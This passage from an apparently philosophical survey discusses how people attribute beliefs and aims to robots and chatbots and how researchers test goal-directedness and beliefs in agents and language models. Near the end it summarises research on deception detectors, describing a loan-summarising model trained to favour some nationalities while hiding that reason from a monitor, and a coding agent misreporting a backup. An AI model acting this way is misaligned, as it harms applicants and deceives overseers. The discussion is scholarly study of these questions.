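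The experiments therefore make explanation by aims testable in a way that the philosophical arguments alone did not. They also apply it to particular actions at particular times, whereas philosophers tend to ask whether rats, or robots, have aims. A rat may press a lever to get food in its first week and press it from habit a month later. In the experiments with the chain and the lever, two actions a second or so apart seem to have depended on the food in different ways. Devaluation can also reveal an aim behind one monotonous movement, whereas Bennett's unity condition requires many signs and many movements.

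The experimenters counted presses, which does not establish that the rat presses less because the food now disgusts it. Rats sometimes have to taste the sugar again before they press less, and this seems to suggest that they need to discover how unpleasant it has become. However, the result requires only that tasting the sugar lowers the value the rat gives it, and a state could do that without feeling like anything to the rat.

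## Studies of how people explain robots and chatbots

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a box with a door. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, who chased and fought one another. Presumably none of them thought that a triangle could be angry. People readily use psychological words for things that move in certain ways, so saying that a robot "wants" something is, by itself, weak evidence of what the speaker believes about it.

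A robot can have this effect without looking like a person. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which Kazunori Terada and colleagues offered people Dennett's three stances as ways of explaining a motorised wheelchair. People favoured the intentional stance more when the wheelchair reacted to what was going on than when it moved in a fixed cycle.

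### The same behaviour in a person and a robot

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, showed 90 Swedish-speaking university students captioned pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. For 47 of the students Ellis was a woman, and for the other 43 a humanoid robot, but the captions were the same. Ellis's behaviours included mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, burning a cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked the dinner. The students rated on a seven-point scale how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was. They also rated the plausibility of various causes, such as a conscious goal, a temporary state or a disposition.

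The ratings for the woman and the robot were very similar, with average intentionality ratings of 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. Of more than fifty comparisons between the causes that students found plausible, only twelve differed significantly, and nine of those concerned goals or dispositions. Students were less willing to explain the robot's behaviour by its dispositions, though this may be because the Swedish word on the form can also mean a personality trait.

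The differences over goals are harder to interpret. Students rated a conscious goal as a slightly better explanation of the fantastic cake when the woman made it (6.4 against 5.8 for the robot), and of the burnt cake when the robot burned it (2.3 against 1.4 for the woman). Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see robots as more ready than humans to do bad things on purpose. But the paper's results section and discussion are inconsistent about whether students rated the robot's bad behaviour as more or less intentional than the woman's. The ratings for goals can also be explained by students being less sure about the robot. In both cases the robot's rating is closer to 4, the middle of the scale, where ratings tend to move when people are unsure. The students also agreed with one another a little less about the robot than about the woman.

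Participants judged that the robot had much less control than the woman over lying and over being happy. They did not seem to be thinking of its body, because its clumsy fingers might then have led them to judge that it also had much less control over breaking the glass.

The captions limit what these results can show. A student who reads that the robot lied and then has to rate the causes of the lie has already gone along with the idea that it can lie. Thellman and colleagues similarly point out that anyone watching a Donald Duck cartoon can explain that he is chasing the chipmunks because they are after his pancakes, without believing that he exists.

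### Explanations in people's own words

Researchers can avoid suggesting answers to people by asking them to explain the behaviour in their own words and sorting the explanations afterwards. The psychologist Bertram Malle devised a widely used scheme for this, which *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* summarises. The scheme separates the reasons an agent acted on from mere causes, and beliefs from desires. It also records whether the speaker used a mental word.

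Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner turns towards the kitchen and someone explains why. "A wheel slipped" gives a cause. "It wants to recharge" gives a desire using the mental word "wants", and "to recharge" gives the same desire without a mental word. "Because its dock is in there" mentions only the dock, but the same kind of explanation would give a belief if a person were going to the kitchen.

Maartje de Graaf and Malle coded people's free explanations of robots in this way in 2019. Thellman and de Graaf cite the result, together with the kitchen study, as evidence that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans. The free explanations are better evidence than the kitchen ratings alone because people came up with them themselves, but the result still concerns only the form of the explanations. A person who says that the vacuum cleaner turned "to recharge" may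 be giving its reason for turning, or may only be saying what the turn is for, as one might say that a kettle switches off to save electricity.

### Kindergarten children and a Lego robot

Levy and Mioduser (2007), in *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?*, followed six Israeli kindergarten children, aged from five and a half to six and a quarter, as they moved between the two kinds of explanation. Each child met an interviewer for five sessions about a week apart. In some tasks the child programmed a Lego robot by dragging icons that paired what a sensor detected with what the robot should do. In others the child watched the robot run a program somebody else had written, and explained what it was doing.

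In the easiest task, the robot followed a flashlight out of a dark cave, which took one pairing: go forward when the sensor detects light. Next it drove across a white sheet of paper on a dark rug and then patrolled the paper's edge, which took two pairings, forward on light and turn on dark. Later tasks added a touch sensor on top of the robot, so it behaved differently when somebody put a hat on it.

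Levy and Mioduser sorted the children's explanations into psychological ones, technical ones (which mentioned sensors, movements or the program), and mixtures of the two. The table shows how many children gave each kind before the interviewer helped them. A recording fault lost one child's answers to the first two tasks, and another child has no answer for the third.

| What the robot did | Psychological | Mixed | Technical |
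|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a flashlight (one pairing) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Patrolled the paper (two pairings) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Flashed at dark spots, and spun when wearing a hat | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sought black squares or ignored them, depending on the hat | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The children mostly explained the flashlight task technically, but none of them gave a purely technical explanation of the patrol. One girl, Naomi, said that the robot did not know what the white was and did not want to see the rug. Levy and Mioduser think that the children knew the robot was a machine and could say how it worked as long as one pairing was enough. When there was more to keep track of, the children could sum it up in a few words by giving the robot an aim. As they got more practice at programming, they went back to talking about sensors and rules, even though the tasks got harder.

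That explanation is plausible, but it is based on five or six children who all did the tasks in the same order. A robot that patrols an edge may simply look more purposeful than one that follows a light.

If this account is right, the children explained the robot's behaviour by its aims when they could not yet work out the mechanism. McCarthy would have accepted such explanations, since he defended ascribing beliefs to machines on much the same grounds. Jonathan Bennett would say that the children explained the patrol wrongly, because one simple rule about light and dark accounts for it.

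Naomi used the rule alongside a purpose, though. When the interviewer asked what happened at the rug, she said that the robot turned, and a moment later that it turned so that it would not see the rug. Malcolm thought that a complete mechanical explanation would leave no room for a purpose. Naomi had only part of such an explanation, but she added a purpose to it.

The interviewer's questions had a large effect. Once she began asking about particular movements and conditions that a child had left out, 19 of the 22 explanations were purely technical and the other three were mixed. But the natural answer to a question such as what the robot does when it gets to the rug is a movement, so the children may still have thought that the robot wanted something.

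### Whether people mean what they say

One experiment compared what people say about a robot in passing with what they say on reflection. Participants saw a photograph of an interviewer, either a robot or a human, and read the transcript of a health interview in which the interviewer was polite or rude. They then summarised the interview in their own words and marked adjectives as true or false of the interviewer. In both tasks, they described the robot in distinctly human terms. Later they answered a survey about whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings, and they attributed very little of these to it. Participants who had read about the robot attributed somewhat more to it than those who had read about the human.

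Some of the first descriptions may have been meant seriously and been literally true, even if the machine had no feelings. A recorded message can be rude because of its wording, so someone who calls it rude need not retract that on learning that the machine felt nothing. Other people may have been speaking loosely and become more careful when they saw the word "feelings" on a form. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it asked about robot interviewers in general, not about what each person had just written.

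Datteri reports that in 2019 Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke distinguished the mental states people attribute to robots from those they believe robots really have. Somebody who says that the vacuum cleaner thinks its dock is in the kitchen may mean it literally, in a technical sense or as part of a game, like the visitor who said the cleaning robot was afraid. Or they may have no opinion about its mind and find that talking this way helps them predict where it will go next, which is all that Dennett's intentional stance requires.

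One could object that attributing a thought to something means believing that it has one, not merely saying so. The two questions would then be the same, and people who are playing along or have no opinion would not be attributing anything. This may be only a dispute about the word "attribute". Either way, researchers cannot tell what people believe from their sentences alone.

The Instance test, published by Serena Marchesi and colleagues in 2019, is the most elaborate questionnaire in this field, and it has the same difficulty. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of a robot called iCub, and people move a slider towards whichever of two descriptions they prefer. In one scenario, iCub is playing cards and leans towards its opponent's hand while the opponent is looking away. The two descriptions are that iCub was trying to cheat and that it was "unbalanced for a moment". The average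 slider position gives a score from 0 to 100.

Datteri points out that the score does not show whether people believed the description they chose or merely found it useful, and that some may avoid the psychological option for fear of looking naive. He also doubts that the test always offers a real alternative to psychological explanation. When iCub hands a girl a ball she has pointed at, the supposedly mechanical description is that it "tracked the girl's hand movements". On one view, tracking something means having an internal state that represents where it is, which is fairly close to having a belief about it.

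People's later inferences and actions are more revealing than which sentence they prefer. Thellman and de Graaf report an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot. The person distracted Pepper and, while it was looking away, moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Of the viewers, 19% explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed the human was deceiving it. This is a belief about somebody else's mind, and Thellman and de Graaf think that robots have no working capacity for such beliefs. When the robot later negotiated with the viewers over how to share something, these people were less willing than the others to accept offers they considered unfair.

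How participants explained the robot was therefore associated with how they treated it, as one would expect if they meant what they said. But the experimenters did not control who credited Pepper with the belief. People who are quick to suspect others of scheming might both notice the deception and reject an unfair offer.

People also look for hidden motives when an offer is too good. If a stranger offers you money to take a free biscuit, you may well suspect that something is wrong with it. *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch) reports that earlier experiments found the same suspicion, though weaker, when the small humanoid robot Nao made an unreasonably generous offer instead of a human being. People would be unlikely to suspect a hidden motive if they were attributing motives only as a figure of speech. But the motive need not be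 the robot's, just as customers who are wary of a free trial distrust the company offering it.

### Whether it helps anyone to predict a robot

Datteri objects that research on the intentional stance has tested only half of it. The questionnaires measure whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether they expect it to act rationally on them, which Dennett's predictions require.

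His example is the vacuum cleaner heading for the kitchen with its battery light on. Somebody might think that it wants to recharge, believes its dock is in the kitchen, and will do whatever is most rational given that desire and belief. Somebody else might ascribe the same belief and desire but connect them to its movements by a fixed rule: when it wants to recharge, it turns towards the room where it believes the dock is. The two people would get the same score on a questionnaire about beliefs and desires, and they will predict the same movements as long as nothing is in the way. But if the kitchen door is shut, the first may expect the machine to try the kitchen's other door, while the second may expect it to keep bumping into the shut one.

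Datteri is right that this is worth finding out, particularly for machines such as self-driving cars. A pedestrian who thinks that a car does not want to hit her still has to judge whether it will act accordingly. But he goes too far in suggesting that an observer could ascribe beliefs and desires to a machine while assuming that it always acts as irrationally as it can. If a robot vacuum cleaner always drove away from its dock when it supposedly wanted to recharge, it is hard to see what would make this a desire to recharge rather than a desire to stay away. People can expect a robot to be irrational now and then, as they do with each other, but some connection with sensible action seems to be part of what "wants" means.

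To test for the missing half, Datteri suggests borrowing from a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues on twelve-month-old babies. The babies repeatedly watched a ball curve around an obstacle. When the obstacle was removed, they were more surprised to see the ball follow the old curve than go straight, although the straight path was new to them. Apparently they expected the ball to take a sensible route to its destination, and had not simply learned how it moved. A second group had watched the same curve with the obstacle behind the ball, so that the detour had never made sense. The design resembles the maze experiments on rats, but it tests only what the babies expect of the ball, not the ball itself.

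Expecting sensible behaviour is useful only if the expectation comes true. In 2020 Thellman and Ziemke wrote that no research had yet looked at how well people predict a robot's behaviour from assumptions about how it perceives its surroundings, despite the interest in how people ascribe mental states to robots. Thellman and de Graaf list this among the field's open problems, because robots perceive the world differently from us and people may find it hard to understand what a robot perceives.

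A cleaning robot may back away from black rugs as it does from stairs. Its owner could predict this from the intentional stance only if she already knew how the sensor works. We already have a fair idea of what a dog or a child can see and hear, but we may need an engineer to tell us what a robot perceives, and by then we could often predict its behaviour from its design.

The people who thought that Pepper had seen through the trick were in a worse position. If Thellman and de Graaf are right about what robots can do, anyone who predicted Pepper's behaviour from its suspicions would be relying on suspicions it did not have.

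### Counting words, and asking about chatbots

Researchers can also study psychological language by analysing existing texts. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, removed the name of a system from a sentence and used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". They applied this measure to fifteen years of research papers and to news articles about them. The papers described systems in steadily more human-like terms over the period, most of all in papers about language models, and news headlines scored higher than the research they reported.

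This method has an advantage over counting verbs such as "knows" and "wants", because a count can include irrelevant sentences and miss relevant ones. "AI needs more data" contains what looks like a mental verb but probably means no more than "cars need petrol". A sceptic's statement that ChatGPT understands nothing would also be counted, because it contains "understands". A count would miss "it turned left to recharge", which explains behaviour by an aim without using any mental word. In the Lego study, a boy called Ron said that the robot "saw the light", and Levy and Mioduser classed the explanation as technical because they could tell from the rest of the conversation, which a word count would leave out, that he was describing what the sensor did. Even so, this method measures only how human a sentence sounds, and a writer may have chosen the wording because it was shorter.

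Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. About two-thirds allowed at least some possibility that it had experiences, and people who used it more often tended to allow more. By contrast, people ascribed almost no feelings to the robot interviewer on reflection. But the two-thirds could include people who thought it extremely unlikely that ChatGPT felt anything. The survey also does not show whether using a chatbot leads people to credit it with experience, or whether people who are inclined to do so enjoy using it more.

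Chatbots also make it harder to interpret what people say because they apply psychological words to themselves. The robot in the kitchen pictures never told the students that it was happy, but a chatbot may write "I understand" or "I'm sorry" several times in one conversation. A user who later says that the chatbot understood may simply be repeating the chatbot's phrase. To find out whether the user means it, a researcher would have to ask about something the chatbot had not written, such as whether it would still understand if somebody put the problem in unfamiliar words.

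### From usage to truth

Studies of how people explain robots can show which words people use, what they infer from them and when they hesitate, but not whether the words are true of the robots. Even if every participant agreed that a robot had broken a glass on purpose, it might still not have had a purpose. Similarly, English speakers used to call whales fish, and a survey at the time could have recorded this accurately without helping anyone find out whether whales have gills.

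Usage matters more if the meaning of a word depends on how people use it, as Wittgenstein thought it did in most cases. The only standard for "knows" would then be the practice of those who use the word. If they applied it to chatbots as readily as to one another, drew the same inferences and accepted the same sorts of correction, it would be hard to argue that they were all misusing it. On this view, surveys would be evidence about what "knows" means, and a philosopher who claimed that it could apply only to living creatures would have to explain why so many competent speakers disagreed.

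However, the practice of using words includes withdrawing them. People stopped calling whales fish when they learned more about whales, and so came to accept standards by which their earlier usage was a mistake. The most informative studies of robots would therefore tell people how the machine works and see whether they withdraw what they said about it. Hanfling predicted that the colleagues of his artificial man would not withdraw their descriptions. Naomi did not withdraw hers, though she was five and knew only one rule.

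Even if nobody withdrew what they had said, the machines might know things in the old sense, or the meaning of "know" might have widened, as that of "memory" did when engineers borrowed the word. If "knows" came to apply to anything that reliably gives the right answer, "The chatbot knows where Burundi is" would be true, but we could no longer infer from it that the chatbot could look at a map and change its mind.

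## Tests on artificial agents and language models

Besides asking people about robots, researchers test the machines themselves, which has some advantages over studying rats. They can run the same agent thousands of times, change one thing in its surroundings, and read or alter the numbers inside it. They can also calculate how much better one explanation predicts its behaviour than another.

### Four turns in a maze

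Suppose a robot like Khepera drives through a maze with four junctions, turning left or right at each. The route to its charger is left, right, right, left, and the robot follows it. One hypothesis is that the robot is trying to reach the charger and makes the correct turn nine times out of ten. Another is that its turns have nothing to do with the charger, so each turn it made had a probability of 0.5.

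The probability of the whole route is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.656, under the aim hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625, under the device hypothesis. If we thought the hypotheses equally likely beforehand, we can apply Bayes' rule by dividing each number by the sum of the two. This gives a probability of about 0.91 for the aim hypothesis and about 0.09 for the device hypothesis.

That looks like good evidence of an aim, but random turning was a weak alternative to compare it with. Someone who has seen the run could suggest that the robot follows a fixed routine of left, right, right, left, with a one-in-ten chance of error at each turn. This explanation also gives the route a probability of 0.656, so the odds are even again.

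There are 16 possible routines of four turns. If nothing favoured this one before the run, each should get only a sixteenth of the device hypothesis's prior probability. The probability of the route, averaged over all 16, is then 0.0625 again, and the run still favours the aim hypothesis. But if the critic had read the routine in the robot's program, or had seen the robot take the same route fifty times before, this routine should get all of the device hypothesis's prior probability, and the run cannot decide between the two hypotheses.

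Moving the charger can distinguish the aim hypothesis from the routine hypothesis. Suppose the route to the charger is now right, right, left, left, and the robot takes it. The aim hypothesis gives this a probability of 0.656. The old routine matches only two of the four turns, so the routine hypothesis gives it a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0081. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the aim hypothesis now has a probability of about 0.99.

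However, this result counts against only this particular routine. If a lamp stands over the charger and moves with it, a rule that turns the robot towards the brighter side may predict the new route just as well. The experimenter then has to move the lamp and the charger separately.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, applied this kind of calculation to a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They defined a device as a system that chooses each move based only on what is in front of it and the direction of its last move. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so more than 100 trillion different devices are possible. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and takes the best step towards it, apart from some proportion of mistakes. Orseau and colleagues averaged the predictions within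 each group and gave the two groups equal probability at the start.

The table shows how badly each group predicted some of the paths. The numbers are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better, and a number lower by about 0.7 means twice the probability.

| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
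| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the trip to the magenta balloon, the difference makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would probably not have got there at all.

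The calculation gave random movement a 0.92 probability of being a device, though neither group predicted it well. It allows no third possibility, so it favours whichever group predicts slightly better. A simple reaction explained the wall-follower's path better than wanting a balloon did. Orseau and colleagues say that one might be tempted to describe the wall-follower as wanting to avoid walls, but none of their agents had that goal, so the test did not assess that description.

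The comparison also depends heavily on which agents are allowed. In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to another. Agents with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than devices did (92.14 against 64.49, where lower is better), but agents that could occasionally change goals predicted the same path far better (30.30). Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability is subjective, since it depends on what the observer already knows and which explanations the observer can use.

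They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. Under Bennett's unity condition, the mechanical rule would take precedence. Their example at the other extreme is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. It only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. On this approach, explaining a system's behaviour by an aim can be justified even if the system never looks ahead to the result.

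### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score systems instead of sorting them into two categories. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider cheese-seeking mice at every level of success. At each level they assume that the mouse's behaviour is otherwise as random as possible, and they keep whichever of these imaginary mice best predicts the real one. That is the one that succeeds 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's choices is

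0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that chose at random would score 0. Scores add up over a series of choices, so a longer task can provide more evidence of a goal.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since a mouse is no more likely by chance to miss the cheese every time than to find it every time. MacDermott and colleagues say one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

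The measure was tested on simulated agents that had to cross a small grid without being blown over a cliff. The more random an agent's moves were, the closer its score was to zero. Enlarging the target from one square to as many as four in each direction also lowered the score for reaching it, even though the agents still behaved perfectly. An easy goal can be reached in many ways, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying.

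But the score stayed high when the researchers let the computer search for the goal that fitted best. The agents always went to the nearest target squares, as if they wanted only those squares. Someone who saw only their behaviour would have inferred a narrower goal than the one the researchers had used to produce it.

Random guessing is again a weak baseline. A clockwork mouse that turned towards the stronger smell of cheese would also score 0.69, although one simple rule explains all its behaviour. A high score therefore shows that the behaviour reliably leads to an outcome, but not that an aim explains the behaviour better than a mechanism does.

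The score also depends on which outcomes we choose to measure. If the outcome is the system's own action, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because we can suppose that it wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model by the text it writes would not be very informative. Because the score covers only the situations a system usually gets into, two nearly identical agents can also score very differently if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid. The researchers suggest that changing the situation, as moving the charger does, might help distinguish a true goal from one that merely happened to fit.

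### One degree of belief and sixteen answers

We expect someone who thinks it will probably rain to say so, take an umbrella and refuse to bet at even odds that it will stay dry. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models' answers are consistent in this way.

They gave nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases of each of three kinds:

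- Profiles of patients from an American health survey, who might have chronic kidney disease.
- Transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which the players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves.
- Descriptions of social science experiments, where the model had to forecast which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The model had to answer one with a number, one by choosing a range of probabilities, and one on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

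One of the 13 prompts let the model choose its own standard for deciding. The other 12 set the standard in one of three ways. For a 20% standard, the model was told to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, told that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. Anyone who cares only about the average result should say yes in all three cases when the probability of disease is above 20%. Other prompts set the standard at 5%, 10% or 33.3%.

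Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a model has one degree of belief about each case, *z*, between 0 and 1, and that all its answers depend on *z*. For each yes-or-no question *j*, they used the formula

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* log [*z* / (1 − *z*)],

where *p* is the probability that the model says yes. Both logarithms are of odds: a *z* of 0.2, for instance, means odds of one to four that the patient is ill. The number β*ⱼ* must be positive, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill can never make the model less willing to screen. Together α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* fix the threshold, the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely, and a larger β*ⱼ* makes the change from no to yes more abrupt.

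If α is 6.6 and β is 3 for one of the screening questions, the threshold is 10%. A model whose degree of belief is 20% will then recommend screening about 92% of the time, and one whose degree of belief is 5% will recommend it about 10% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder estimated these numbers from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* only from the answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, or inferred it only from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood.

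One measure of the predictions was concordance, which is how often they put two cases in the right order when the model's answers to them differed. Guessing would score about 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 and accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for less capable models did much worse on both measures.

### What would have counted as failure

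The method would have failed if a model's answers about each patient had been unrelated to one another. For example, a model might have called one patient very likely to be ill but refused to screen him, called another very unlikely to be ill but bet that she was, and shown no pattern across the rest. No single degree of belief per patient would predict such answers, and concordance would be close to 0.5. An occasional contradiction would not matter much, since the formula predicts probabilities of answers and people contradict themselves too.

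The test can fail because the formula is restricted. A single number with enough decimal places could encode any 16 answers, so finding a number that fitted them would mean nothing by itself. A fit means more because the formula requires the number to act as a belief should, with higher values making a model steadily more willing to say yes. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers and allowing more complicated curves. Neither change detectably improved the predictions. If a second number had helped a lot, "how strongly it believes this" would have been a poor summary of what lay behind the answers.

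In a harder test, they then predicted types of decision that they had not used to estimate the formula. They estimated it from two of the three ways of stating the standard, such as thresholds and costs, and applied it to the third, in this case bets. They also estimated it from two subjects and applied it to the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much less accurate for the others.

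The weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have degrees of belief, but not hold them as probabilities. This is a generous interpretation, because the more a model's threshold can vary with the wording, the less its degree of belief helps us predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder also left out any case in which one of a model's 16 answers was unreadable. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, and may have made that model look more orderly than it was.

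The strong models' results are good evidence that ascribing beliefs to them helps predict what they will do, at least in decisions like these. But an ordinary medical program could calculate a patient's risk, print it, and compare it with whatever threshold the user typed in. It would pass the kidney test, and many people would not say that it believed anything. The language models did the same across three very different subjects, working from descriptions in ordinary language, which makes it more natural to compare them with a believer. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

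The experiment shows less about what the models want. A prompt that offers four points for a correct bet gives the model a goal along with the question. If the model bets accordingly, it can act on a goal it was given, but this doesn't show whether it wants points.

### When beliefs and aims are both unknown

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is hard to tell, in ordinary conversation, what a language model believes and wants. Beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so if we know two, we can often work out the third. We know roughly what animals want, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most of it. When a dog digs under a tree, we can guess that it believes there is food there. With a language model, we may know neither the belief nor the desire.

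Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that the last train leaves at ten, when it leaves at eleven. Three different explanations predict this statement. The chatbot may believe that the train leaves at ten and want to help. It may know that the train leaves at eleven and want the traveller to leave early. Or it may have taken something in the conversation as an invitation to play a careless ticket clerk.

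If a railway clerk said that a train left at ten, we could watch whether he hurried to catch it himself. A chatbot that can only write does nothing comparable. If we ask it again and it says eleven, we have two statements and no obvious way to tell which one expresses its belief. Changing the conversation to find out may also change what it believes, or make it play a different role. Smith and colleagues think these problems make a model's beliefs and aims harder to establish than an animal's, and perhaps not always definite.

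People's beliefs are also somewhat indefinite. In one example, a man arrives at work and says that he has left his keycard at home. There may be no answer to whether he believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in his coat pocket, but we can still predict that he will ask someone to let him in. The uncertainty about the chatbot is more serious because the rival explanations differ on whether it is trying to help.

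The same difficulty can arise when a model's words have practical effects. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications, which a second copy of the model then approved or rejected. The training rewarded the summariser for favouring applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It might have been hiding its reasons from a monitor, or it might have just acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess that it acquired a habit, because the training was so narrow.

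An experimenter could try something like an outcome devaluation test by telling the model, without retraining it, that nobody will penalise it for mentioning nationality any more, and seeing whether it immediately becomes more open. If it did, this would suggest that it had been avoiding the penalty. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have a habit or might not have believed the message. The same difficulty arises with people who keep pressing a key for a snack they no longer want.

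Smolin and Wilder partly avoid the problem by telling the model its aim and what is at stake, so that its choice is evidence of a belief. The strongest models' thresholds were close to the ones in their instructions. But the screening and betting decisions were hypothetical, so the experiment compared what the models said about likelihood with what they said they would decide.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, see no reason why writing should not count as acting. They point out that a person who could act only by sending messages could still have beliefs and desires. That seems right, but we would learn what she wanted from what happened after she sent her messages. If she ordered soup, complained when it did not come, and stopped complaining once it did, we would conclude that she had wanted soup.

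Whether a system acts in words therefore matters less than whether it can respond to the results of its words. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has backed up a folder, but then refuses to delete the original and checks the backup again. Its conduct gives us a reason to doubt that it believed its report. Smith and colleagues also recommend studying systems that take actions of this kind, though they warn that doing so leaves more possible explanations to rule out.

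Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, advises against treating fluent writing as evidence of beliefs or desires. Smolin and Wilder's test does not rely on fluency, since the weaker models' answers fitted together less well even though those models can also write fluently.

### Representation and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has internal states that represent the world and is disposed to act in ways that make sense as pursuing goals. They argue that language models meet the first requirement, but that the evidence on the second is inconclusive.

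Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but it learned to predict legal moves, even in a large class of games they had left out of its training.

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside the model using probes, which are separate programs trained to read a feature from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. But the probes might have computed the board from traces of the moves, in which case the model might not be using a board at all. To test this, the researchers altered the activity to correspond to a different position. The model's predictions changed to match the new position and included moves that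 were illegal on the real board.

This is strong evidence that something in the network keeps track of the board and helps to produce the moves. Goldstein and Levinstein mention later work suggesting that the model also relies on a collection of rules of thumb. Even without those, it would be an exaggeration to say that Othello-GPT believes a square is black in the way a player does, because a player uses that belief to try to win. Othello-GPT learned which moves tend to come next, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it wants to win.

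Goldstein and Levinstein look for dispositions to act in games and in software agents. They cite a study in which ChatGPT played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After playing the responder, the GPT-3 version tended to offer more as the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests some grasp of strategy, but the earlier conversation might also have influenced the model's offers without the model having any goal.

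Coding agents are better candidates. They break a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails, so many different steps serve one goal. But the user chooses that goal, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that the agents typically start each session with no memory of the last. They also cite the argument that the agents' apparent goals may be a patchwork produced by their training, their standing instructions and the user's request.

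They consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in wording can make a language model behave quite differently. One reply, much like Chalmers's view of quasi-agents, is that each conversation produces a separate agent. Smolin and Wilder's results give this some support. They had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. Evidence from a different piece of reasoning still helped predict the answers, though usually less well. So if the models believed anything, some of their beliefs were specific to one conversation and some were common to several.

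Another reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its inconsistent statements are lies that serve that goal. This explanation could fit almost anything a chatbot says. Testing it would require describing in advance something a chatbot would do only if it wanted to please, and finding a case in which pleasing the user conflicted with its other supposed goals.

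### Naming what is inside

Chalmers has proposed a research programme called propositional interpretability. It would explain what goes on inside an AI system in terms of the system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a door is shut or wanting it to be open. Ideally, researchers could log a system's beliefs and goals as they changed.

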